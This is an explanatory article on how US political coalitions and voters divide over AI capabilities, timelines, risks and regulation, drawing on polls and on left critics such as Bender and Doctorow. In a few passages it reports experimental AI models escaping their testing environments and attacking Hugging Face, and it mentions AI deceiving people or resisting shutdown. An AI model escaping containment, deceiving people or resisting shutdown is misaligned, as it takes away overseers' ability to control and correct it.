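# How political coalitions form opposing views on AI capabilities and risks

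## What the coalitions disagree about

Political coalitions in the United States disagree about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) is, how soon it might surpass people, how dangerous it is and what government should do about it. A coalition is a set of politicians, groups, media and voters who usually act together, and each of the two main parties contains several. President Donald Trump, a Republican, says the United States is winning an AI race against China. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, wants a federal ban on the most advanced kind of AI.

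The split between those two men only roughly follows party lines. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also opposes the AI companies, and Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, described a backlash that is making "strange bedfellows" across the country. On the left, some of the industry's harshest critics think its products are much weaker than advertised and regard talk of all-powerful machines as a distraction.

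### Four kinds of statement

Much of the confusion comes from running together statements of four different kinds. Hacking makes a convenient illustration. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that experimental models had escaped their secure testing spaces, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). People who read that news might go on to assert any of the following:

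- AI systems can break into a company's computers without a person directing each step. This is a capability claim, a statement about what AI can do now.
- Within three years they will do it better than any human team. This is a timeline claim, about when AI will reach some higher level of ability.
- Such a system could shut down a country's hospitals or banks. This is a risk claim, about what harm AI does or could do, and how likely it is.
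- Companies should need federal approval before they release an advanced system. This is a policy preference.

None of these implies the next, and people combine them in almost every way. Suppose a police department uses face recognition software that often identifies the wrong person. One resident concludes that AI is weak but harmful, because the software's mistakes put innocent people in jail. A second expects the next version to recognize everyone and welcomes it as a safe way to catch criminals. A third expects the same accuracy but fears it will end privacy. A fourth isn't worried, because he thinks the software is so useless that the police will soon drop it.

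Real coalitions hold these mixes too. Trump's mix is "AI is powerful and safe". On September 13, 2026, he said "Whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*), and the next day he told technology executives that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). "AI is weak but harmful" has a longer history on the left. Research from 2016 found racial bias in face recognition and in software that advises on prison sentences. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, this research energized the academic field that many left-leaning critics come from.

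People's policy preferences are especially weakly tied to their other views on AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, tells company leaders who fear the pace of development to slow down themselves without involving the government. Nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China, as Justen points out, but people cite that goal to argue both for and against regulating AI at home and restricting sales of advanced chips to foreign buyers.

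To find out which kind of statement people disagree about, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists and technologists. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and values. In this scheme, a capability claim is a current fact and a timeline claim is a forecast. A risk claim usually combines a forecast with a belief about causes, and a policy preference also depends on values.

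In a comparison of 9,182 pairs of arguments about whether AI threatens human existence, each pairing an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other outright. The share was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships, where optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things. The contradictions over human existence came mostly from forecasts and causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about what AI can do at present and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

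This result may not hold in party politics. The guests were mostly specialists, who may well share a view of present-day AI that voters and members of Congress do not, and "AI is oversold" is a claim about present-day AI. Another limitation is that language models did the sorting, though two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, and this finding probably does apply to politics, where unstated definitions cause at least as much confusion.

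### What the words mean

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a passage. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that its next guess will be slightly better. Over an enormous body of writing, the model acquires grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Developers then train it further, using people's ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it can hold a conversation, work through a problem in steps and act by browsing the web or running programs. The term "autocomplete" describes only the first stage of this training. Nobody writes the finished model's behavior line by line, which makes it hard to predict. Kaste (2025), reporting for NPR, described researchers who fear that this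 method has made it harder to "align" AI, or keep its behavior in line with human interests.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and no such AI exists yet. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word generally refers to something beyond even "artificial general intelligence", a system that would equal human reasoning. Politicians use it more loosely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, applies the term to any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "Match" sets a much lower bar than "far more capable than the best", so someone could consistently think that the bill's version is close and the stronger version is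 decades away. Trump has proposed "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". When he says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", it's hard to tell whether he is making a claim about timelines.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Sanders raised this worry in an interview when he asked whether anyone wants a machine that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Trump calls the worry a hoax and describes it as robots "marching into our Cities". The definition doesn't require robots or extinction, so it would include a program that copied itself onto computers its operators couldn't reach, whatever the program did next. Misuse is a separate danger, because a terrorist who gets help from AI in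 designing a weapon still controls the AI. The Sanders–Casar bill covers both dangers. Its list of warning signs includes help with designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the capacity to deceive people, and a system's capacity to modify its own functions.

The coalitions mean different things by "safety". *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (Axios, June 2024) compared the word to "election integrity", which everybody supports but nobody defines the same way. Gage lists the meanings in an earlier edition of *The AI Factions*. Groups that worry about catastrophe use the word for the risk of extinction, critics of biased software use it for discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters use it for the safety of children. Technology investors on the right tend to see it as a trick that big companies use to get rules that shut out smaller ones.

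### Four positions, and people who fit none of them

Four broad positions organize most of the political argument:

- Left critics who think AI is oversold, many of them from research on bias in automated systems, hold that talk of future catastrophe flatters the companies and draws attention from the harm that unreliable products do today.
- Left politicians who think AI is powerful and dangerous, led by Sanders and by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want the law to stop or slow the most advanced systems before people lose control of them.
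- The right that wants fast development, which includes Trump, Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants to build quickly under few rules and regards warnings of catastrophe as fantasy or as a ploy.
- The right that distrusts AI companies, with Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the former representative Marjorie Taylor Greene among its best-known voices, fears for jobs, children and traditional family and religious life.

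This division into positions is coarse. Gage (2026) counts six camps in the post-election edition of *The AI factions*, and one of them, the "AI Populists", includes people from both positions on the left. Its members care mainly about who owns and controls AI, a concern compatible with almost any belief about how capable the systems are. Many elected officials also fall between the positions. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have worked on a narrow plan under which companies would test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said in September 2026 that "we must slow down development".

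Anyone who describes these coalitions also has a position among them. Justen works at a center for AI journalism funded by Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of research on catastrophic risk. This is some reason to be cautious about Justen's account of the left critics, who have long competed with that field for attention.

AI researchers' views don't fit neatly with either party. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible, back the warnings about extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reject both the utopian and the catastrophic forecasts and expect AI to change society much as electricity did. The safety groups, which formed around the fear of catastrophe, are an awkward match for the left in particular, because their typical member likes technology, including driverless cars.

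Company leaders are even harder to assign to a coalition. In September 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This put them at odds with a president who had championed their industry, but it did not make them allies of Sanders, whose bill would require government approval of their products and threaten violators with up to 20 years in prison.

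Money from the AI industry also goes to rival political networks. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network has one campaign fund for Democrats and another for Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the rival network, Leading the Future, which wants a single federal law to override state rules and also supports candidates from both parties. A safety researcher at OpenAI, however, signed a statement supporting the Sanders–Casar ban. A person's employer is therefore a poor guide to what they believe, let alone which party they help.

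### From caucuses to campaigns

These divisions are recent. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, dates the bipartisan period of American AI policy to 2017–2022, when few legislators had a party line to follow.

- 2017: Members of the House found an AI caucus with both parties in it, and senators follow in 2019.
- 2019 to 2022: State legislators introduce nearly 150 bills on AI, some with strong support from both parties.
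- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: Elon Musk and others sign an open letter that asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, a letter that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not sign, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted.
- May 2023: Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies endorse a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
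- January 2025: Trump returns to office and revokes President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, with Bannon and Sanders on the same side.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order that sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- July 2026: OpenAI's experimental models attack Hugging Face.
- September 12, 2026: The heads of the biggest AI laboratories call for a slower pace.
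- September 14, 2026: Trump calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.
- September 23, 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil their bill to ban superintelligence.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats gain more than 40 House seats in the midterm elections, and voters side against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

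## What surveys show about party differences

Voters divide by party over AI much less than the politicians who represent them do. Until the summer of 2026, Democrats and Republicans gave pollsters similar answers about how capable AI is and how dangerous it is overall, but they disagreed sharply about regulation and about whether to trust the government with it. In September 2026, two polls also found wide party differences over the speed of development and how serious the risks are.

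### How large a gap has to be

A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular survey answer. Part of any gap is due to chance, because a pollster who interviewed a different thousand people would get slightly different results. The margin of error that pollsters publish applies to the whole sample. The margin for a gap is much larger, because each party makes up only about a third of the sample and the gap combines the errors from both.

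Take a July 2026 poll by YouGov, a company that surveys volunteers from its online panel. It covered 1,110 adults, about 340 of them Democrats and 370 Republicans. Suppose that half of each party would give a certain answer if YouGov could ask everybody. The sample would still show some gap, and 95% of the time that gap would be smaller than

1.96 × √(0.25/340 + 0.25/370) ≈ 0.074,

or about 7 points. Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that takes in 95% of chance results.

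Weighting raises the threshold. No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters count some people's answers more heavily than others'. In the June 2026 survey behind YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues poll results* (2026), the weights ran from 0.053 to 6.705, so one respondent counted more than 120 times as much as another. The more unequal the weights, the less information the sample holds. A simple random sample of 1,110 people has a margin of error of 2.9 points, but YouGov reports a margin of about 4.0 for its July poll, which is 1.36 times as large. Multiplying 7.4 by 1.36 gives a threshold of 10 points.

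AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, publishes a separate margin of error for each party, which helps readers judge whether a gap between the parties is larger than sampling error. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports margins of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans in a poll of 1,165 adults. The margin for the gap between them is √(5.4² + 6.0²), or about 8 points. In a poll of this size, a gap smaller than 8 to 10 points is therefore weak evidence that the parties differ, though larger polls can detect smaller gaps.

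The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. YouGov's panelists are volunteers, and AP-NORC, which recruits at random, had a cumulative response rate of 7.4% in July. People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't in ways that weighting can't correct. Pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew Research Center and the Annenberg Public Policy Center count independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while YouGov counts them as independents. YouGov's Democrats and Republicans are therefore more committed to their parties, so the gaps between them are likely to be somewhat larger.

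### Capability

Few pollsters ask what AI can do now and report the answers by party. The most direct question, from an *Economist*/YouGov poll conducted from May 29 to June 1, 2026, was how AI's thinking and reasoning compare with humans'. Republicans split almost evenly, with 43% rating AI worse and 42% rating it about the same (24%) or better (18%). Democrats leaned toward "worse", but YouGov's article gives no percentages for them.

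Among all adults, 43% rated AI "worse" than humans and 38% rated it "about the same" or "better". If Republicans made up a third of the sample, everyone else must have averaged about 43% and 36%. Republicans would then be only 6 points more likely than other people to rate AI at least equal to humans. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) gives the sample size as 1,604 adults, and chance alone could produce a difference like that in a poll of this size. Democrats could still be further from Republicans than independents are. The difference by age was clearer, with 48% of adults under 45 rating AI the same or better, compared with 31% of older adults.

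In July, YouGov asked people to compare AI's thinking with their own and that of 13 public figures. For most of the figures, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say AI thinks better. The exceptions were Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Elon Musk, whom Democrats were more likely to rank below AI. Some respondents were clearly using the question to insult a politician. Overall, 52% said AI thinks better than Trump and 51% said the same of Biden, but only 33% said it thinks better than the average person. The results for the less partisan figures suggest that Republicans rate AI a little higher, but YouGov did not report the size of the difference.

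People who use AI a lot were also more likely to rate it above humans, whether the task needed facts, complex reasoning or creativity. YouGov says Republicans use AI more than Democrats, which could explain some of the difference. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys of mostly the same people, shows almost no difference in use by the summer. In June and July, 34% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

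*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested what people know about AI's abilities. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the survey, which was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For each ability on a list, respondents said whether AI already had it, would acquire it within some number of years, or never would. The firm scored 16 of each respondent's answers. About a quarter of the sample got 12 or more right, and 15% got seven or fewer. Many people knew that AI can translate correctly and recommend films. Just under half correctly answered whether it can deceive humans, and fewer correctly answered whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

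Low scorers leaned Republican and moderate, and high scorers leaned independent. This is weak evidence that Republicans know less about AI, because the firm profiled the high and low groups but gave no average score for either party. The low group was also young, and 78% of it had no college degree, either of which could account for its politics. An answer key like this one also goes out of date quickly. In the fall of 2025, it counted running a successful company as something AI couldn't do.

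Among high scorers on the test, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop "superhuman" AI (the survey's term for superintelligence), compared with 48% of low scorers. Fear of advanced AI therefore doesn't seem to come from ignorance of what present systems can do.

In the fall of 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to believe that powerful AI is coming, even though some of the left's best-known critics call it hype. Sixty-five percent of Democrats and 67% of Republicans expected people to develop superhuman AI eventually. When Bryson Gillette asked the same about AI that could work at the level of a human expert, 73% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans expected it.

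### Speed

In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said "too slowly", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The size of the partisan gap varies from poll to poll.

In the May–June poll by YouGov, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap well within the margin of error. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that the shares were 76% and 54% in AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, a 22-point gap that is far larger than chance would produce. Fox News had found a difference in the same direction among registered voters in January.

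Most of the change is among Republicans. The answer options don't explain this, because their effect should have appeared in both parties. About 12% of YouGov's respondents picked none of the three speeds, while nearly all of AP-NORC's picked one, which should have raised the share of both Republicans and Democrats saying "too fast". AP-NORC asked about development "in the U.S.", which may have made some Republicans think of the race with China, and the two organizations recruit their panels differently. Or opinion may really have changed, since Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax ten days before AP-NORC's survey began. A majority of Republicans still disagreed with him about the pace.

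### Danger

The longest series on general worry comes from Pew, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, against 46% of Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the shares were 50% and 51%. Concern had fallen among Republicans and risen steadily among Democrats, from 31% in 2021. The convergence was real, because a 13-point gap is much too large to be due to chance in surveys of Pew's size (5,023 adults in 2025).

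This reversal is evidence against the view that worry about AI comes naturally to the left or the right. The Pew question is broad, though, and doesn't distinguish people who fear for their privacy from people who fear extinction.

Two later surveys also found the parties close together. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 27.1% of Democrats and 29.0% of Republicans rated its benefits as very or extremely large. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative. None of these party differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap by AI use was much larger, with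 54% of those who hadn't used AI in the past month expecting a negative impact, compared with 29% of heavy users.

The parties agree less when a question names a particular kind of harm. In the same Annenberg survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected it to be bad for the environment. The gaps were smaller on privacy (74% to 65%) and children's safety online (66% to 57%), where majorities of both parties were pessimistic. In the spring, 57% of each party expected AI to help medical research. The gap was widest on the environment, a longstanding Democratic concern, so people may be applying existing worries to a new technology.

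Opposition to local data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, grew in both parties. Between the March and July survey waves, the share of Democrats opposed to new ones in their area rose from 57% to 69%, and the share of Republicans rose from 39% to 54%. The gap between the parties hardly changed, but Republicans in July were nearly as likely to oppose new data centers as Democrats had been in March.

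In another poll with *The Economist*, from September 18 to 21, 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The earlier surveys show no gap between the parties comparable to this 24-point one. The wording may explain part of it, because two groups can agree that a danger exists but differ on whether it is "very serious". But the Annenberg survey also had a strong answer, "very negative", and in the summer 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans chose it.

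### How the wording changes the answer

Small differences in a question can change the result by more than any partisan gap. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents said there is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Three and a half months earlier, only 22% of respondents to a YouGov poll agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, while 50% disagreed.

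A newspaper could use these numbers to report either that most Americans fear extinction or that few do, because the two polls asked different questions. The YouGov statement, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicts a certain outcome from one specific event. The Politico question asks only whether something could happen, and it covers AI of any kind. One person can consistently give both answers: somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might well call it a "real possibility" and would certainly reject the statement that everyone will die. Alarming news in the months between the polls, including the attack on Hugging Face, may also have raised the later number, but the difference in wording is large enough to explain most of the gap.

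The answer options a poll offers also affect its results. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 26% of registered voters in an early March 2026 NBC News poll had a favorable view of AI and 46% had a negative one. Barrab's *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* reports that a HarrisX poll found 56% favorable and 36% unfavorable. More than a quarter of NBC's respondents took neither side, compared with 8% of HarrisX's. This explains some of the difference between the polls but not all of it, because among respondents who took a side, 36% were favorable in NBC's poll and 61% in HarrisX's. Any single poll is therefore weak evidence of the level of support for AI. Gaps between the parties are more reliable because both parties answered the same question, but they can also change with the wording.

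### Trust and what people want from government

The parties divide most consistently over who should regulate AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump's return to office, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans. Anderson and Bishop pointed out that Democrats thus trusted a foreign regulator more than their own country's. Democratic distrust of the people then writing American AI rules can explain this pattern, but a general distrust of AI rules can't.

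CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes a similar division, with Democrats and independents skeptical and Republicans roughly split. However, Fox News' January poll found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had barely changed since 2023, under presidents of both parties. Either most people's doubts have little to do with who is president, or doubt rose in one party as it fell in the other, leaving the total about the same.

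Democrats are still more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, but majorities of both parties want it. In the summer Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So did 58% of Republicans, even though the president from their own party opposes new rules. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and Labow found similar shares in the two parties.

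Republicans and Democrats differ more on competition with other countries. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that it is extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that AP-NORC's respondents divided in the same way over competing with countries like China. Many Republicans evidently want AI to go slower and also want the United States to lead. Politicians in both parties can find support for their position in these surveys, depending on which question they quote.

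Trust in some AI companies has also become more partisan. The Axios Harris Poll 100 rates the reputations of the most visible brands in America. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though it had angered the Trump administration earlier in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

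These are points on a reputation score, not percentages of people, so the threshold worked out above doesn't apply. If Democrats were simply turning against AI, Anthropic's score should have split along party lines as well. It seems more likely that people judge each company partly by its relations with the president.

Polls on which party would handle AI better seem to conflict. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put Democrats significantly ahead among likely voters in September 2026. That same month, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, in which AI was the only issue where Republicans were ahead. Fox News (2026) had found a small Democratic lead in April. AP-NORC also asked the question, and YouGov asked it twice, first for *Party Handling of Issues poll results* (2025).

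| Poll | Democrats better | Republicans better | Some other answer or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | 18% | 20% | 63% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| YouGov, June 2026 | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 (Rothschild) | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | 23% | 21% | 56% |

None of these five leads is larger than chance could produce. The share of people who picked a party varies, depending mostly on whether the pollster gave them a way not to choose. When pollsters offered answers such as "neither", "both about the same" or "not sure", more than half of respondents chose one. In June, only 41% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans told YouGov that their own party was better on AI, compared with 79% and 83% on immigration. Most voters did not yet see AI as one party's issue.

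### Which gaps are real

The last column below gives each poll's threshold, using the same error calculation. Several are estimates because some pollsters don't publish how many Democrats and Republicans they interviewed.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI will be developed | Bryson Gillette, fall 2025 | 65% | 67% | 2 | 6 |
| More concerned than excited | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 | 4 |
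| Very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 | 6 |
| Negative impact on the country | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 | 7 |
| Advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 | 8 |
| Developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 | 6 |
| Risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 | 10 |
| Bad for jobs | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 66% | 50% | 16 | 7 |
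| Too little regulation | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 | 7 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 | 5 |

Surveys show that the parties differ on AI regulation, trust and jobs. The differences on AI's general danger in surveys before September 2026 are within the margin of error, and so is the difference on whether superhuman AI will arrive. Republicans may rate AI's present abilities slightly higher than Democrats do, but the evidence is too weak to be sure.

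The two September gaps are too large to be due to chance, and two pollsters using different methods found them within ten days of each other. It is less certain that the gaps will last, because Republicans were the more worried party as recently as 2023.

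## The left critics who say AI is oversold

Some of the left's best-known writers on technology think that AI companies exaggerate weak products to sell them, and that warnings of human extinction are part of the sales effort. Most Democratic voters are less skeptical, since about two thirds of them expect people to build superhuman AI eventually. The critics' view is strongest in universities and left-wing magazines. It combines two independent arguments, that a chatbot can't understand what it writes and that companies profit when people believe it can.

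### Form and meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University set out the argument about language two years before ChatGPT appeared. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), reasoned as follows:

1. A language model learns only from form, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They use "language model" for a system whose only training task is to predict text.
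2. Meaning connects form to something outside language. A person who says "Open the window!" has an intent that concerns an actual window.
3. A body of text contains the words but not the intents, so it doesn't show which go with which.
4. A system that learns from form alone therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to an intent that somebody can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent. They argue that a system shown only the expressions has no way to learn which intents go with them. They borrow a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese.

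Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, type messages to each other through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at spotting statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well. When the woman at the other end describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus fails here because useful advice requires a link between words and things. GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

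In a second thought experiment, someone trains a model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never shows it what any program does when it runs. They then ask the model to run one. Bender and Koller agree that this is unfair to the model. Their point is that the training data leave out what it would need for the task.

They conceded that language models learn "some reflection of meaning" that is very useful in practice. They also accepted that a system might learn meaning from text together with photographs, or from data on how people respond to what others say.

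### From the octopus to *The AI Con*

A 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the idea its slogan, "stochastic parrot". *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) explains the phrase as describing a program that pieces word patterns together statistically without understanding what the text means. Researchers have cited the paper about 8,000 times, according to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, which disagrees with the critics but quotes them at length.

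In 2025 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the argument to general readers in a book, *The AI Con*. They call AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets", and expect it to make people's jobs worse without replacing them. Bender suggests testing claims about "artificial intelligence" by replacing the term with a sillier one, such as "mathy maths", and seeing whether the claims still sound plausible. She considers some uses of machine learning good, such as spell-checkers.

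Left-wing magazines published similar views. *n+1* credited language models with "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but not with judgment or intelligence, and predicted in the fall of 2025 that their progress would stall. A writer in *The Nation* compared what AI knows to a calculator's knowledge that 2 plus 3 is 5. *Transformer* chose these passages to criticize them, so they may be blunter than the full articles. None of the passages mentions the exceptions that Bender and Koller allowed.

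The novelist and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow combined the argument about language with the one about money in a December 2025 speech, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, published by Pluralistic. He called a chatbot "a word guessing program". He compared expecting a mind to emerge from a bigger one to breeding faster and faster horses and waiting for a mare to give birth to a locomotive.

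### Who gains from exaggeration

Doctorow starts his explanation of the AI boom with the stock market, where investors pay more for a company that they expect to grow. By his figures, they value Target at $10 for every dollar it earns and Amazon at $36. If they decided that Amazon had stopped growing and valued it like Target, its shares would lose 72% of their value without any fall in its earnings. Executives whose companies already dominate their markets therefore need a new story about growth, and Doctorow lists online video, cryptocurrency, the metaverse and AI as a series of such stories.

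AI is promoted as being able to do people's jobs. Doctorow imagines a salesman who tells a hospital to fire nine tenths of its radiologists, saving $20 million a year, and pay half of the savings to the AI company. The remaining radiologists must check the machine's work too fast for anyone to stay attentive, and they take the blame when it misses a tumor. Doctorow calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur", and these radiologists "reverse centaurs" because they assist the machine. He would welcome the same software as a second opinion that made radiologists slower and more accurate, but he doesn't think anyone is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in that.

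Transformer calls it odd to claim both that AI can't do the work and that employers are replacing workers with it. The two claims are compatible, because a boss can buy a bad product, and a hospital's patients may have nowhere else to go. But Doctorow's account requires that employers stay fooled or don't care about quality, which becomes harder to believe the longer they keep paying for AI. Transformer says AI laboratories' revenue is growing five- to tenfold a year.

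The critics argue that warnings of extinction help sell AI, because they imply that a machine able to destroy the world must also be able to make a great deal of money. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, was making this argument by April 2023. That month, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him for *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI* about a column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) calls the practice "doom marketing" and includes governments among its audiences.

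Doctorow adds that a ban on destroying humanity would cost the companies nothing, because no business plan includes income from "turning the human race into paperclips" (a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal without limit). That is true of a ban on extinction itself, but the ban that Sanders and Casar have proposed would cost the companies money, because it covers any system that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Doctorow thinks the companies have promised their investors such a system.

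Finally, these critics argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that is already happening. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, names data centers and "AI war machines". Phillips, who disagrees with the critics, lists their other concerns as surveillance, the taking of people's data, energy use and the appalling conditions of data workers in poorer countries. Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggeration can also cause harm directly, because overstated claims have encouraged armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready and have made people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes.

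### Criti-hype

The critics call warnings that help the seller "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Suppose a company advertises a camera that can detect lies. A critic who warns that employers will soon know every worker's secrets has accepted the company's main claim and given it free publicity. It would be more useful to find out whether the camera works and what happens to the workers it wrongly flags as liars. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a related complaint Vinsel made in 2024, that scholars who denounce the harms of technology often prefer to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, over the ones that are hurting people now.

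Doctorow applies the idea to the critics' own allies. He thinks an artist who protests that AI is about to take her job is repeating the sales pitch to bosses who want to hear that it's true.

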